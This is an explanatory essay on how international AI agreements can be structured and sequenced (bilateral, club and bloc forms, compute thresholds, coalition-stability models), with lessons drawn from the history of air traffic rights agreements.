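# How to structure and sequence international AI agreements: bilateral deals, plurilateral clubs and blocs

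## What forms can an international AI agreement take, and what is there to sequence?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states or groups of states make commitments about how they or their companies build, test, sell or use AI systems. Governments have made many such agreements since 2019, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, adopted its AI principles. UNESCO followed with a recommendation on ethics in 2021, the G7 with a code of conduct for developers in 2023, and the Council of Europe with a framework convention in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that many of these initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It reviews treaty proposals from researchers who want firmer agreements between states, because the hardware supply chain is global, harm from AI crosses borders,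 and a state that regulates alone fears losing ground to one that does not.

A government that accepts those reasons still has to decide whom to sign with first, what the agreement should cover and how strict its duties should be. Sequencing means choosing the order in which parties join an agreement, topics are added and duties become stricter.

### Who the parties are

A bilateral agreement has two parties, usually two states. The AI example is half-built: the United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September 2026, and it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US administration's official term for AI.)

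A plurilateral agreement, or club, brings together a limited group of states that chose to take part. It may stay closed or admit others later. For example, ten countries in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026.

In a bloc-to-bloc agreement, two or more groups of states each act as a single party. There seem to be none on AI so far. The European Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, already deal with each other this way. They have an air transport agreement, and their ministers issued a joint statement in April 2026 on matters from security to human rights (The Brussels Times, *EU, ASEAN chart new course on Indo-Pacific but human rights divide remains*, 2026). A bloc can also make an agreement with a single state. The EU and Canada launched an "Alliance for the Future" in Montréal in October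 2026 (Council of the EU, *Joint Statement*, 2026), a bilateral arrangement that involves twenty-eight states.

A multilateral agreement is open in principle to all states. One example is the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 and which covers AI among other digital matters. Scholars often use the word more broadly. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, under which three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles about a whole class of actions. A ten-state club could qualify. The narrower sense is more useful for sequencing because it sorts agreements by who may still join. But Ruggie's definition also considers how general the rules are, which matters because two states can trade chips for inspection rights on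 terms that fit only them, while an agreement open to many others needs rules that also suit states that didn't negotiate it.

Some bodies have features of more than one form. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its aims, as listed in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026), extend to all humanity, but its membership is so far that of a large club. Agreements can also change form. For example, a bilateral agreement becomes plurilateral when a third state accedes, that is, joins after the founders have made it.

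### How firmly the text binds

An agreement's legal force does not depend on how many parties sign it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. American constitutional law uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that need the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A US president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. An executive agreement still binds the United States under international law, but it lacks the proof of political backing that a Senate vote provides.

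A memorandum of understanding usually records what ministries or agencies intend to do, without creating a legal duty. It suits technical work, and the British and American governments used one in April 2024 for cooperation between their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A political declaration is even looser. Leaders or ministers state a shared view or aim, and a state that ignores it damages only its reputation.

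The San Francisco Declaration shows how drafters use wording to distinguish a declaration from a treaty. In the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories are "participants", where a treaty would normally have "parties". They "declare our common understanding", where treaty parties would normally undertake that they "shall" do something. Such wording matters more than the document's title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain bound both states, although Bahrain's minister maintained that he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement.

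The number of parties to an agreement doesn't determine whether it is legally binding. Two states can reach an informal understanding or sign an arms-control treaty. The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty with a limited group of signatories, whereas the Global Digital Compact is backed by the whole UN membership but is not legally binding. Natorski describes the commitments that states negotiate in AI multilateralism as soft law, meaning they have no legal force. That describes what governments have been willing to sign so far, and they might sign something different later or in smaller groups.

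### Parties, topics and strictness

The order in which parties sign is the easiest part of a sequence to see. According to VOA, five partners signed Pax Silica's founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, and nine signed the San Francisco text eleven months later.

Countries can also add topics one at a time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing would work out ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. Neither topic requires either side to give up any chips, which is presumably part of why these two came first.

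Strictness is harder to spot because it can depend on a number in an annex. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs). Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, Robert Trager and co-authors 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act also treats general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. The lowest of these thresholds is ten thousand times lower than the highest, so two treaties with otherwise identical wording could impose quite different obligations.

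The parties can also change the compute threshold after signing. As algorithms improve, the same result takes less computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study thresholds in national regulation, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. That is fast for a committee of governments, and it would be impossible if each change to the treaty had to be ratified.

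The order of agreements can matter even when every country agrees on the final treaty. Suppose there are three countries. Alder owns most of the world's AI chips. Birch, its rival, owns a fair share. Cedar owns few but has a large market. All three end up in the same treaty, which requires them to report every large training run and admit foreign testers before releasing a model.

Alder, Birch and Cedar can reach the same treaty by different routes. On one route, Alder and Birch begin by reporting to each other, Cedar joins them, and all three admit outside testers only after some years of smooth reporting. On another, Alder and Cedar accept both reporting and testing at the outset, and Birch signs later because it wants to sell into their joint market. The order matters if the talks collapse after the first step. The first route would leave Alder and Birch informed about each other's training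 runs but with no outside testing, while the second would leave Alder and Cedar with well-tested models and Birch, a powerful rival, with no obligations. If only one state takes on one duty at each step, and each state accepts reporting before testing, the three can reach the treaty in 90 different orders.

### What the states would be agreeing about

Proposals for AI agreements repeatedly concern three very different subjects of negotiation: compute, frontier models and safety testing. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Safety testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, before or after its release.

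Chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers. Girish Sastry and co-authors called compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase that Scholefield and colleagues repeat. An inspector can find a data centre, a government can refuse an export licence, and both can count chips, though less precisely than "quantifiable" suggests. *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which is a problem for a treaty that relies on chip counts alone.

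Access to compute through the cloud, and to models through their developers' servers, works more like a subscription. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns governments that foreign providers of closed models can restrict, degrade or end the service. Open-weight models are harder to take away, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies. Their licences may still forbid some uses, as the licence for Meta's Llama models does with most military applications.

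A government can easily share test results with another and still have them, but it cannot take them back afterwards. The results are harder to interpret than to share. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet be used to certify that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Governments that share results therefore need to agree on how to interpret them before they can agree on how to respond.

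These differences affect the order in which steps are taken. A provider can grant cloud access for a year and withdraw it if the other side breaks its commitments, so access is a plausible early offer, when the parties have little trust in each other. Shipping chips and disclosing test results are both nearly impossible to reverse, though a party may give up so little by disclosing a result that it can do so early anyway.

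### Where the compute is

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. The first two figures come from Epoch AI's count of large AI chip clusters as of May 2025. Epoch AI published a newer estimate in October 2026, using customs records and production data to work out where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, gives a recent figure for Europe, but that figure is assumed rather than measured.

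| Source | What the figure covers | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | Compute capacity, from a count of known clusters | 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | no figure |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | Current capacity by electrical power | no current figure | about 11% | about 5% (with the UK and Norway) |

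The older numbers come from a fairly small sample. Their accompanying chart gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China 231,000 and the other six G7 members together 79,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million, so the clusters counted hold under a tenth of it. The dates differ somewhat, but not enough to explain that gap. A country's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5 per cent of world compute by electrical power but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. A treaty that weighted its members by power consumption would therefore give China more than twice the influence it would have if they were weighted by H100-equivalents.

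All the estimates put the United States in the lead, which is why the choice of first parties matters so much. A group without the United States can hold little more than a quarter of the world's compute, however many members it has. Suppose the drafters include a critical-mass clause, under which the agreement takes effect only when parties with a stated share of the activity have joined. If they set the share at half of all compute, the United States meets it alone, and no group can meet it without the United States. If they set it at 80 per cent, the United States and China together meet it on either set of figures. The United States and the EU reach exactly 80 per cent on the figures of November 2025, but about 77 per cent if one combines the newer American share with Europe 2031's assumption for Europe. Whether those two could start the treaty by themselves therefore depends on which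 figures the negotiators use. China could not block the start by staying out on either set of figures, since everyone else together holds at least 85 per cent.

A supercomputer's location is also an imperfect guide to who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many of the systems it counted are available remotely, so their users may be in another country. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the chips. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would struggle to sign a treaty in its own name.

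A state with little compute has other reasons to care whom it signs with first. Abecassis and colleagues say that middle-sized economies must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weak without them, and they advocate that these countries pool their resources to build frontier models together. Their claim that such a project could reach the frontier is much more contestable than their account of the dependency. Still, a middle-sized state that signs first with a supplier will mostly be negotiating for access, while one that signs first with its peers may have something to withhold later.

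Countries' shares of compute will change while governments negotiate. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11 per cent of compute by the end of the decade, more than Europe, based on announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Some of those data centres will never be built. But if even half of them are, an agreement whose founding members are chosen by their compute shares in 2026 will leave out several states whose consent it needs by 2031.

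## How do the number and order of parties change what can be agreed?

No court can make a state sign a treaty, and a state that has signed can usually withdraw. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. Barrett (1994) built two models on this condition in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and concluded from both that agreements achieve little beyond what states would do anyway when many countries share a resource.

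Barrett's reasoning about pollution applies to any restraint that also benefits states that do not practise it. A state that benefits without practising the restraint is called a free rider.

### Why a group of four stays at four

In a hypothetical case, ten states consider a safety rule for AI training. Each state that complies loses 10 units and produces a benefit of 3 units for every state, including itself. No state would comply alone, because it would lose 10 units to gain 3.

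| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | (none) | 200 |

With four members, each member earns 2 and each outsider earns 12. A fifth state would earn 5 instead of 12 by joining, so it stays out. If a member left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop. The leaver would then earn nothing, so it stays and keeps its 2.

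An agreement among five members would not be stable. If one left, its payoff would rise from 5 to 12, and the other four would continue because they would still earn 2 each. The four could threaten to end the agreement if a member left, but the threat would not be credible because they would lose their own 2 by carrying it out. Barrett's second model, in which states face the same choice repeatedly, allows only punishments that the members would not want to renegotiate when the time came to impose them.

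The stable size of an agreement is the smallest number of members that can cover their own costs. It depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, not on the number of states in the world, so four members achieve 40 per cent of the possible gain if there are ten states but only 4 per cent if there are a hundred. Higher stakes don't make the agreement larger either. If each state's compliance were worth 6 to every state, two members could cover their costs, so the stable size would fall to two even though the gain from full cooperation would rise from 200 to 500.

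### Adding a benefit for members only

Suppose the club also offers a club good, a benefit worth *a* to each member that outsiders cannot have. For AI, the obvious candidate is access to compute. A state considering a club of *m* members gets 3*m* if it stays out and 3(*m* + 1) + *a* − 10 if it joins. It does better by joining when *a* is more than 7, or in general when *a* > *c* − *b*, where *c* is the cost of complying and *b* is the benefit that one state's compliance gives to each state. This condition does not depend on *m*, so with a club good worth 8 every state would join whatever the others did. An equal penalty on outsiders would have the same effect, since only the difference between inside and outside matters.

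A club good that is too small can reduce membership. If the good is worth 6, two members are enough to cover their costs. Each member of a group of four then earns 8, but could earn 9 by leaving while the other three carry on. Members leave until only two remain, half as many as without the good, because the good makes it easier for the others to continue without the leaver.

Some club goods, such as access to a shared market, become more valuable as the club grows. Suppose each member gains 2 from every other member instead of a fixed amount. A club of three then stays at three, because a fourth state would earn 8 inside and 9 outside. A club of five attracts a sixth state, which would earn 18 inside and 15 outside, and the incentive to join keeps growing until all ten states are members. The two cases differ only in the number of founders. A critical-mass clause that kept the agreement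 from taking effect until five states had signed would prevent the club from stalling at three.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known model of this kind, from Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), uses real data on trade and emissions. Members of the proposed club keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if its own economic welfare rises. He modelled 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. For each version, he looked for a stable coalition, in which no group of regions could make itself better off by joining or leaving together.

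In his example of the United States, the other high-income countries have already joined at a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. About 70 per cent of the change comes from the tariffs it would impose on the remaining outsiders, and the rest from the tariffs it would avoid. The gain from imposing tariffs therefore shrinks as more countries join, and once every country is inside, only the threat of the tariff keeps members from leaving.

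No region joined without a tariff in any version. At a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 2 per cent tariff was enough for full participation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100 the club mostly failed. With medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one, because so many regions preferred to pay the penalty. A large country that bears a tenth of global climate damage would, on its own, price carbon at $2.50 when the global damage is $25 a ton and at $10 when it is $100. It would have to raise its price by $22.50 to join the first club and by $90 to join the second, while the tariff for staying out would cost the same. Negotiators who make an obligation stricter therefore also need a larger benefit reserved for members.

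Nordhaus also ran the model without penalties, starting from the original membership of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for richer countries. In every run, effort collapsed to the level that states would choose separately.

Nordhaus assumes that trade law permits the tariffs and that outsiders do not retaliate, both of which make the club look easier than it would be. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate, and recommended separate but linked agreements instead. Nordhaus's result is also hard to apply to AI, because in his model a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so members are glad to punish outsiders, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale.

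### Should the most willing states start alone?

Every member of Nordhaus's club has the same minimum carbon price, so a higher price drives members away. Many scholars expect this trade-off between depth and breadth in agreements generally. From this, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) concluded in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that large agreements become deeper if they start with a few committed states and admit others later.

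*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) sets out a simplified version of the model it criticises. Eleven states are ordered by how much each wants to pollute, and those that join an agreement vote on a single limit for all members. Under simple majority rule, they adopt the limit that the middle member prefers. If state 1 wants to emit 1 unit, state 2 wants 2 units, and so on, the limit is 6 when all eleven join and 3 when only the first five do.

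The narrow agreement is deeper, but it achieves less at first. If states that want to emit less than the limit keep their emissions unchanged, total emissions fall from 66 to 51 when all eleven states join, but only to 63 when five do. The case for starting small therefore depends on what happens later.

The voting rule can make an early standard last. Downs and colleagues assume that decisions need two thirds of the votes. Suppose the five founders set the limit at 3 and then admit the other six states. Loosening the limit now needs eight of the eleven votes, so state 4 has to agree. It will reject any limit of 5 or more, because that is no closer to what it wants than 3 is. Suppose instead that all eleven states begin together with no limit. Tightening also needs eight votes, so state 8 has to agree, and it will reject any limit of 5 or less. The final members and the voting rule are the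 same in both cases, but the limit ends up below 5 in the first and above 5 in the second.

This does not explain why state 9 would ever join a club that is so strict by its standards. Gilligan points out that a state outvoted in treaty talks can refuse to sign, whereas a district outvoted in a national parliament must obey the law. A club that starts with the willing states therefore needs a club good, a benefit reserved for members, to bring in the rest.

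Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off comes from assuming that every state takes on the same duty. In his own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each invited state, and all of them must accept. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, while a treaty among the four willing states cuts it to about 3.5. The four also cut less in the smaller treaty, emitting 1.47 units together rather than 0.84. The others gain from even a modest cut by the fifth state, so the proposer can ask them for deeper cuts before they would prefer no treaty.

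But the fifth state would be better off outside. It accepts only because a single refusal is assumed to block the treaty, and Gilligan acknowledges that this assumption removes the incentive to free ride. He shows that breadth need not reduce depth, provided that something else has already dealt with the free-rider problem.

When states have different duties, they also have more to bargain over. Nordhaus imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 and decide by majority. They agree on 100 each, but two of them could then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A majority can overturn any split this way, which is one reason he prefers a single price for all. This problem doesn't arise in Gilligan's model because no majority can impose a new division on a state that objects.

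Separate bilateral deals are another way to vary duties. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a multilateral agreement wastes incentives because it offers the same terms to states with high and low costs of compliance. Bilateral deals can fit each state, but each one has to be negotiated, and the number of pairs rises from 45 among ten states to 435 among thirty.

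The trade-off between an agreement's breadth and its depth may also depend on the agreement's stage. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that states face this trade-off when they make their initial agreement, because a large group has more varied preferences, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If they are right, negotiators should be more cautious about the number of founders than about the number of later partners.

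### One at a time or all at once

There are reasons besides willingness to approach one state before another. *Negotiating free trade* (Aghion, Antràs and Helpman, 2007) models a leading country that can negotiate with two others together or in turn. The leader makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the countries can compensate each other, at least through concessions on other subjects.

In the earlier example of three imaginary countries, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each country earns 10 without an agreement, and an agreement among all three is worth 60 in total. If Alder negotiates with Birch and Cedar at once, and a refusal by either ends the talks, it needs to offer each of them only 10 and keeps the remaining 40.

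Now suppose Alder settles with Birch first, again for 10. Cedar's alternative to joining is then to stay outside a deal between the other two. If their deal hurts Cedar, so that it would earn only 4 outside, Alder can bring it in for 4 and keep 46. If the deal benefits Cedar, so that it would earn 16 outside, Alder must pay it 16 and keeps only 34.

Aghion and colleagues proved the general rule that the leader prefers to negotiate one by one when a deal between the two followers would hurt at least one of them, and with both at once when such a deal would benefit both. If it negotiates one by one, it negotiates last with the follower that exclusion would hurt more.

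This matters for AI because some commitments help outsiders and others hurt them. Safety duties resemble environmental ones, which Aghion and colleagues class as beneficial to outsiders. As more states test their models, the remaining states become safer and need a better offer to join. Exclusive trade in chips hurts the states left outside, so they would accept a worse offer. A leader that wants to negotiate step by step therefore has a reason to put the exclusive benefits into the early deals, though this would also give states that join later a reason to resent it.

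In the basic model, all three countries end up in the agreement whichever way the leader negotiates, and the order affects only how they divide the gains. This holds only if the negotiating governments think the full agreement is worth more in total than any smaller one. Otherwise, the order can affect whether they reach a full agreement at all.

### Stumbling blocks and dominoes

Trade economists have argued for decades about whether small deals lead to wider ones. Governments notified 203 preferential trade agreements between 1958 and March 2004, a count consistent with either view. Jagdish Bhagwati, who coined the terms "building blocs" and "stumbling blocs", thought such deals obstruct global free trade. As Aghion and colleagues summarise his view, a small deal may benefit its members but leave them with less reason to liberalise further. Paul Krugman added that, in some circumstances,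 welfare is lowest when the world has merged into two or three customs unions.

Lawrence Summers was less worried, arguing that partial liberalisation is better than none and that a few large blocs can negotiate more easily than many countries. Richard Baldwin argued that closer integration among some countries gives those outside a stronger incentive to join. Each new member enlarges the market from which the remaining outsiders are excluded, so one accession can lead to another. This is known as the domino effect.

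Aghion and colleagues constructed one example in which small trade deals prevent global free trade and another in which they make it possible. In both, governments care only about their producers' profits. In the first, the country leading the negotiations signs with one partner and stops, because adding a third member would reduce joint profits. A ban on small deals would have produced global free trade. In the second, the leader would rather have no agreement than pay both countries to join at once, but it gains from admitting them one at a time, so the same ban would have prevented free trade. When they changed the bargaining rules so that the leader could not commit to the first partner's payoff, or could turn to the second country after the first refused, small deals could obstruct a wide agreement but never help bring one about.

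Bhagwati and Baldwin can both be right, because they describe different people's incentives. Baldwin's argument concerns outsiders, who want to join when exclusion hurts them, while Bhagwati's concerns insiders, who have to agree to admit them. Both groups gain from expansion if the benefit of membership grows as more members join. But if members share a scarce supply, such as priority access to the newest chips, each newcomer leaves less for the rest, and members may turn applicants away. Founders who want the group to grow should therefore set the terms of entry early, before they have much to protect.

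### What is different about AI

The worked example treats states as equals, but about three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Suppose one of the ten states carries out three quarters of the activity and bears three quarters of the total cost of 100, while each state still gains 30 if all comply. The large state then bears a cost of 75 for a benefit of 30, while each of the other nine bears a cost of less than 3 for the same benefit. The nine could compensate the large state with little more than 5 each, though each would prefer to leave this to the other eight. The example exaggerates the imbalance, because a large country also has more people and property to protect. Even so, the state whose restraint matters most may have the least reason to offer it, and the success of the talks may depend on what the others give it in return.

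One defector may also harm everyone. Partial participation in a pollution agreement brings partial benefits, but a single AI developer that released a model capable of helping people to build biological weapons could undo the precautions of all the others. Suppose that the benefit of 30 arrives only if all ten states comply. States then have no reason to free ride, because staying out destroys the benefit, but they must trust one another to comply. If a state believes that each of the other nine will independently comply with probability *p*, it expects a benefit of 30*p*⁹ from complying. That exceeds the cost of 10 only when *p* is above about 89 per cent. With three states, the threshold falls to about 58 per cent.

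This is a strong argument for small agreements, as long as they include every state able to cause the harm. It weakens as dangerous models become cheaper to train and more states gain that ability. In intermediate cases, most of the capable states must comply, but not all. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model, but he noted that various combinations of countries could keep emissions below such a threshold. He thought an agreement might then survive one departure, but not several countries joining and leaving.

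Finally, all these models assume that states know their payoffs, but governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much they would lose by holding back. In the worked example, four members are enough if each state's compliance is worth 3, but seven are necessary if it is worth 1.5. Governments with different views of the danger will therefore disagree about how many partners they need before starting.

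Uncertainty can also change which order is best. In the case where Cedar gains from a deal between the other two, Alder got 40 by negotiating with both at once and 34 by signing with Birch first. But Cedar might refuse the offer because Alder has misjudged what it wants. If all three are negotiating together, a refusal leaves Alder with the 10 it started with. If Alder has already signed with Birch, and that agreement is worth 35 to the pair, a refusal leaves Alder with 25. Alder therefore does better to sign with Birch first when the chance of refusal is above roughly 29 per cent, even though Cedar will then demand more to join.

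## How did air traffic rights move from bilateral deals to agreements between blocs?

Governments have negotiated air traffic rights since 1944. They first tried a treaty meant for all states, and when it failed they turned to bilateral deals. Agreements among larger groups of states came much later, and bilateral deals are still in use.

### What the Chicago conference left open

Delegates from 54 nations met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944 at the invitation of the US government, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that grew out of the conference. They agreed that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and they created a system for making common technical rules. Sovereignty meant that an airline needed permission from every state on its route, so the delegates also had to decide whether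 states should give one another that permission all at once.

According to AirlineGeeks' *80 Years of Commercial Aviation*, the United States wanted every airline to be able to enter any market, while most European and colonial powers regarded traffic rights as a national asset. Each side's position suited its interests, since the United States had most of the long-range transport aircraft, while Britain had few but controlled landing places across its empire.

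Negotiators divide traffic rights into "freedoms of the air". The *International Air Transport Agreement* (International Trade Centre) sets out the first five, which the Chicago delegates defined. Later negotiators added more.

| Freedom | Right | Example for a Dutch airline |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fly over a country without landing | Cross Ireland on the way to New York |
| Second | Land for fuel or repairs only | Refuel in Ireland |
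| Third | Carry traffic from home to another country | Amsterdam to New York |
| Fourth | Carry traffic from another country to home | New York to Amsterdam |
| Fifth | Carry traffic between two foreign countries on a flight that begins or ends at home | New York to Mexico City, on a flight from Amsterdam |
| Seventh | Carry traffic between two foreign countries on a flight that never touches home | New York to Mexico City and back |
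| Cabotage | Carry traffic within a foreign country | New York to Chicago |

The conference put the first two freedoms in one treaty, the Transit Agreement, and all five in another, the Transport Agreement. States could accept either, both or neither. ICAO's *International Air Services Transit Agreement* now lists 135 parties to the Transit Agreement, and its *International Air Transport Agreement* lists 11 to the Transport Agreement. Two of those 11, Greece and Türkiye, attached reservations about the fifth freedom.

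The Transport Agreement also lost seven of the eighteen states that accepted it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *International Air Transport Agreement*). The United States, its main advocate, accepted it in February 1945 and gave notice of withdrawal in July 1946.

Overflight rights were easier to exchange because nearly every state needed them from others and lost little by granting them, whereas commercial rights exposed a national airline to competition. But Russia has never joined the Transit Agreement, China applies it only to Hong Kong and Macao, and Canada left in 1988, so three of the world's four largest countries by area are largely outside it. A state that many routes cross can presumably get more by selling overflight rights in separate deals.

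### Bermuda and its descendants

The United States and Britain settled their dispute in Bermuda in February 1946. Britain wanted governments to control fares and the number of flights, and the United States wanted to leave both to the airlines. Under their compromise, airlines would propose fares jointly through their trade association, IATA, and both governments would have to approve them. Each airline would decide how often to fly, but a government that thought the other country's airlines were flying too often could ask for a review afterwards. An annex listed the permitted routes.

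Five months later, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Transport Agreement. It had found another way to get commercial rights, one that let it choose its partners.

Other governments copied the Bermuda text. Most of them needed an agreement with one of the two governments that wrote it anyway, and they could keep the main articles and negotiate only the annex. Many of the copies were stricter than the original. *Estimating the Gains from Liberalizing Services Trade* (Cristea, Hummels and Roberson, 2017) describes the standard bilateral agreement, in which the two governments name the airports, admit one or two airlines from each side and fix how much capacity each may offer. The US-China treaty of 1980 allowed two airlines from each country to fly between four American cities and two Chinese ones, with at most two round trips a week per airline. Airlines had to submit their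 fares to both governments two months ahead.

Under such rules, airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on refreshments and leg-room, according to the Cato Institute. All of IATA's member airlines had to agree to its fares, so fares tended to be high enough to keep the least efficient airline in business.

Sharing a template did not make the bilateral deals more open. A treaty between every pair of the 54 nations at Chicago would have required 1,431 treaties. By 2005 about 2,300 were in force worldwide, and Cristea and colleagues cite a finding that 70 per cent of them were still highly restrictive. Britain renounced the original Bermuda agreement in 1976, and its replacement, Bermuda II, was more restrictive, letting only two airlines from each country fly between London's Heathrow airport and the United States.

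### Open Skies and the neighbours

The Carter administration began promoting freer bilateral deals in the late 1970s, and the United States signed the first full "Open Skies" agreement with the Netherlands in 1992. *Competition regimes and air transport costs* (Micco and Serebrisky, 2006) lists the main terms of these agreements. Neither government may limit the number of airlines, flights or seats. A fare stands unless both governments object, whereas under the Bermuda agreement either government could block it. Most Open Skies agreements also grant the seventh freedom for cargo, but none opens domestic routes.

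All the US agreements had the same substance. Thompson and Verdier argue for bilateral deals because each can be tailored to its partner. The United States gave up that advantage by using the same terms for everyone, but it could then negotiate quickly with many partners.

American airlines gained little from access to the small Dutch market, but KLM, the Dutch airline, could now fly to any American city. The US government also exempted KLM's alliance with Northwest Airlines from antitrust law, which allowed the two airlines to set fares and schedules together. Travellers from Germany or Belgium could reach the United States through Amsterdam, so those countries' national airlines lost passengers.

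Nine more European countries, all fairly small, signed in 1995. Germany followed in 1996, when Lufthansa wanted the same antitrust exemption for its alliance with United Airlines. The US government would grant the exemption only to airlines from Open Skies countries, which made it a club good. This order of signing is what the domino effect would predict, but it doesn't prove that pressure from neighbours was the cause, because many European governments were also deregulating for their own reasons.

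France signed an Open Skies agreement with the United States only in 2001, and Japan in 2010. Britain never signed a bilateral one while it belonged to the EU. It had the most to protect, because airlines specifically wanted access to Heathrow and would not have accepted Amsterdam as a full substitute. The United States had signed 106 of these agreements by 2013, and *Decarbonizing Air Transport* counts 135 partners.

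### How much the agreements were worth

Micco and Serebrisky measured how the agreements affected charges for flying goods to the United States, using about two million observations from 1990 to 2003. They compared the charges for each product from each country before and after the country signed an agreement, allowing for changes in the cost of sea freight. Air freight charges had fallen by about 2 per cent two years after signing, 5 per cent after four years and 9 per cent after five years or more. When they compared countries in a single year instead, they found no clear difference between those with an agreement and those without. One possible reason is that countries with expensive air freight were keener to sign.

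The fall occurred in rich and upper-middle-income countries. Micco and Serebrisky found no reduction in poorer countries, and they suggest that other barriers to competition or the small size of the market prevented one. Pressure on outsiders may therefore weaken as an agreement spreads, if the states still outside are the ones with the least to gain.

The best-known estimate of the effect on passengers comes from the economists Clifford Winston and Jia Yan, who modelled demand, fares and flight frequency on 500 international routes from 2005 to 2009. They found that open skies agreements saved travellers on US routes at least $4 billion a year, with fares almost 15 per cent lower, according to Brookings' *Open skies*. Agreements with the remaining busy countries would have saved another $4 billion. Brookings' *Airline Passengers Saved $4 Billion through Open Skies Policy* (2016) reports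 that their short-run estimates were much larger, with fares down by about half or more across all 500 routes.

Cristea and colleagues doubt figures that large. Winston and Yan studied only heavily travelled routes, and their long-run estimates compare different countries, which may differ in other ways. Cristea and colleagues followed the same pairs of cities from 1993 to 2008 and found that the agreements lowered average fares by only 2 to 4 per cent. But after five years, traffic was 60 per cent higher than in markets that were still regulated, and new non-stop routes accounted for half of the increase. If one counts the convenience of direct flights as a price cut, prices fell by 8.8 per cent on average, and by 15.3 per cent in cities that gained new direct connections.

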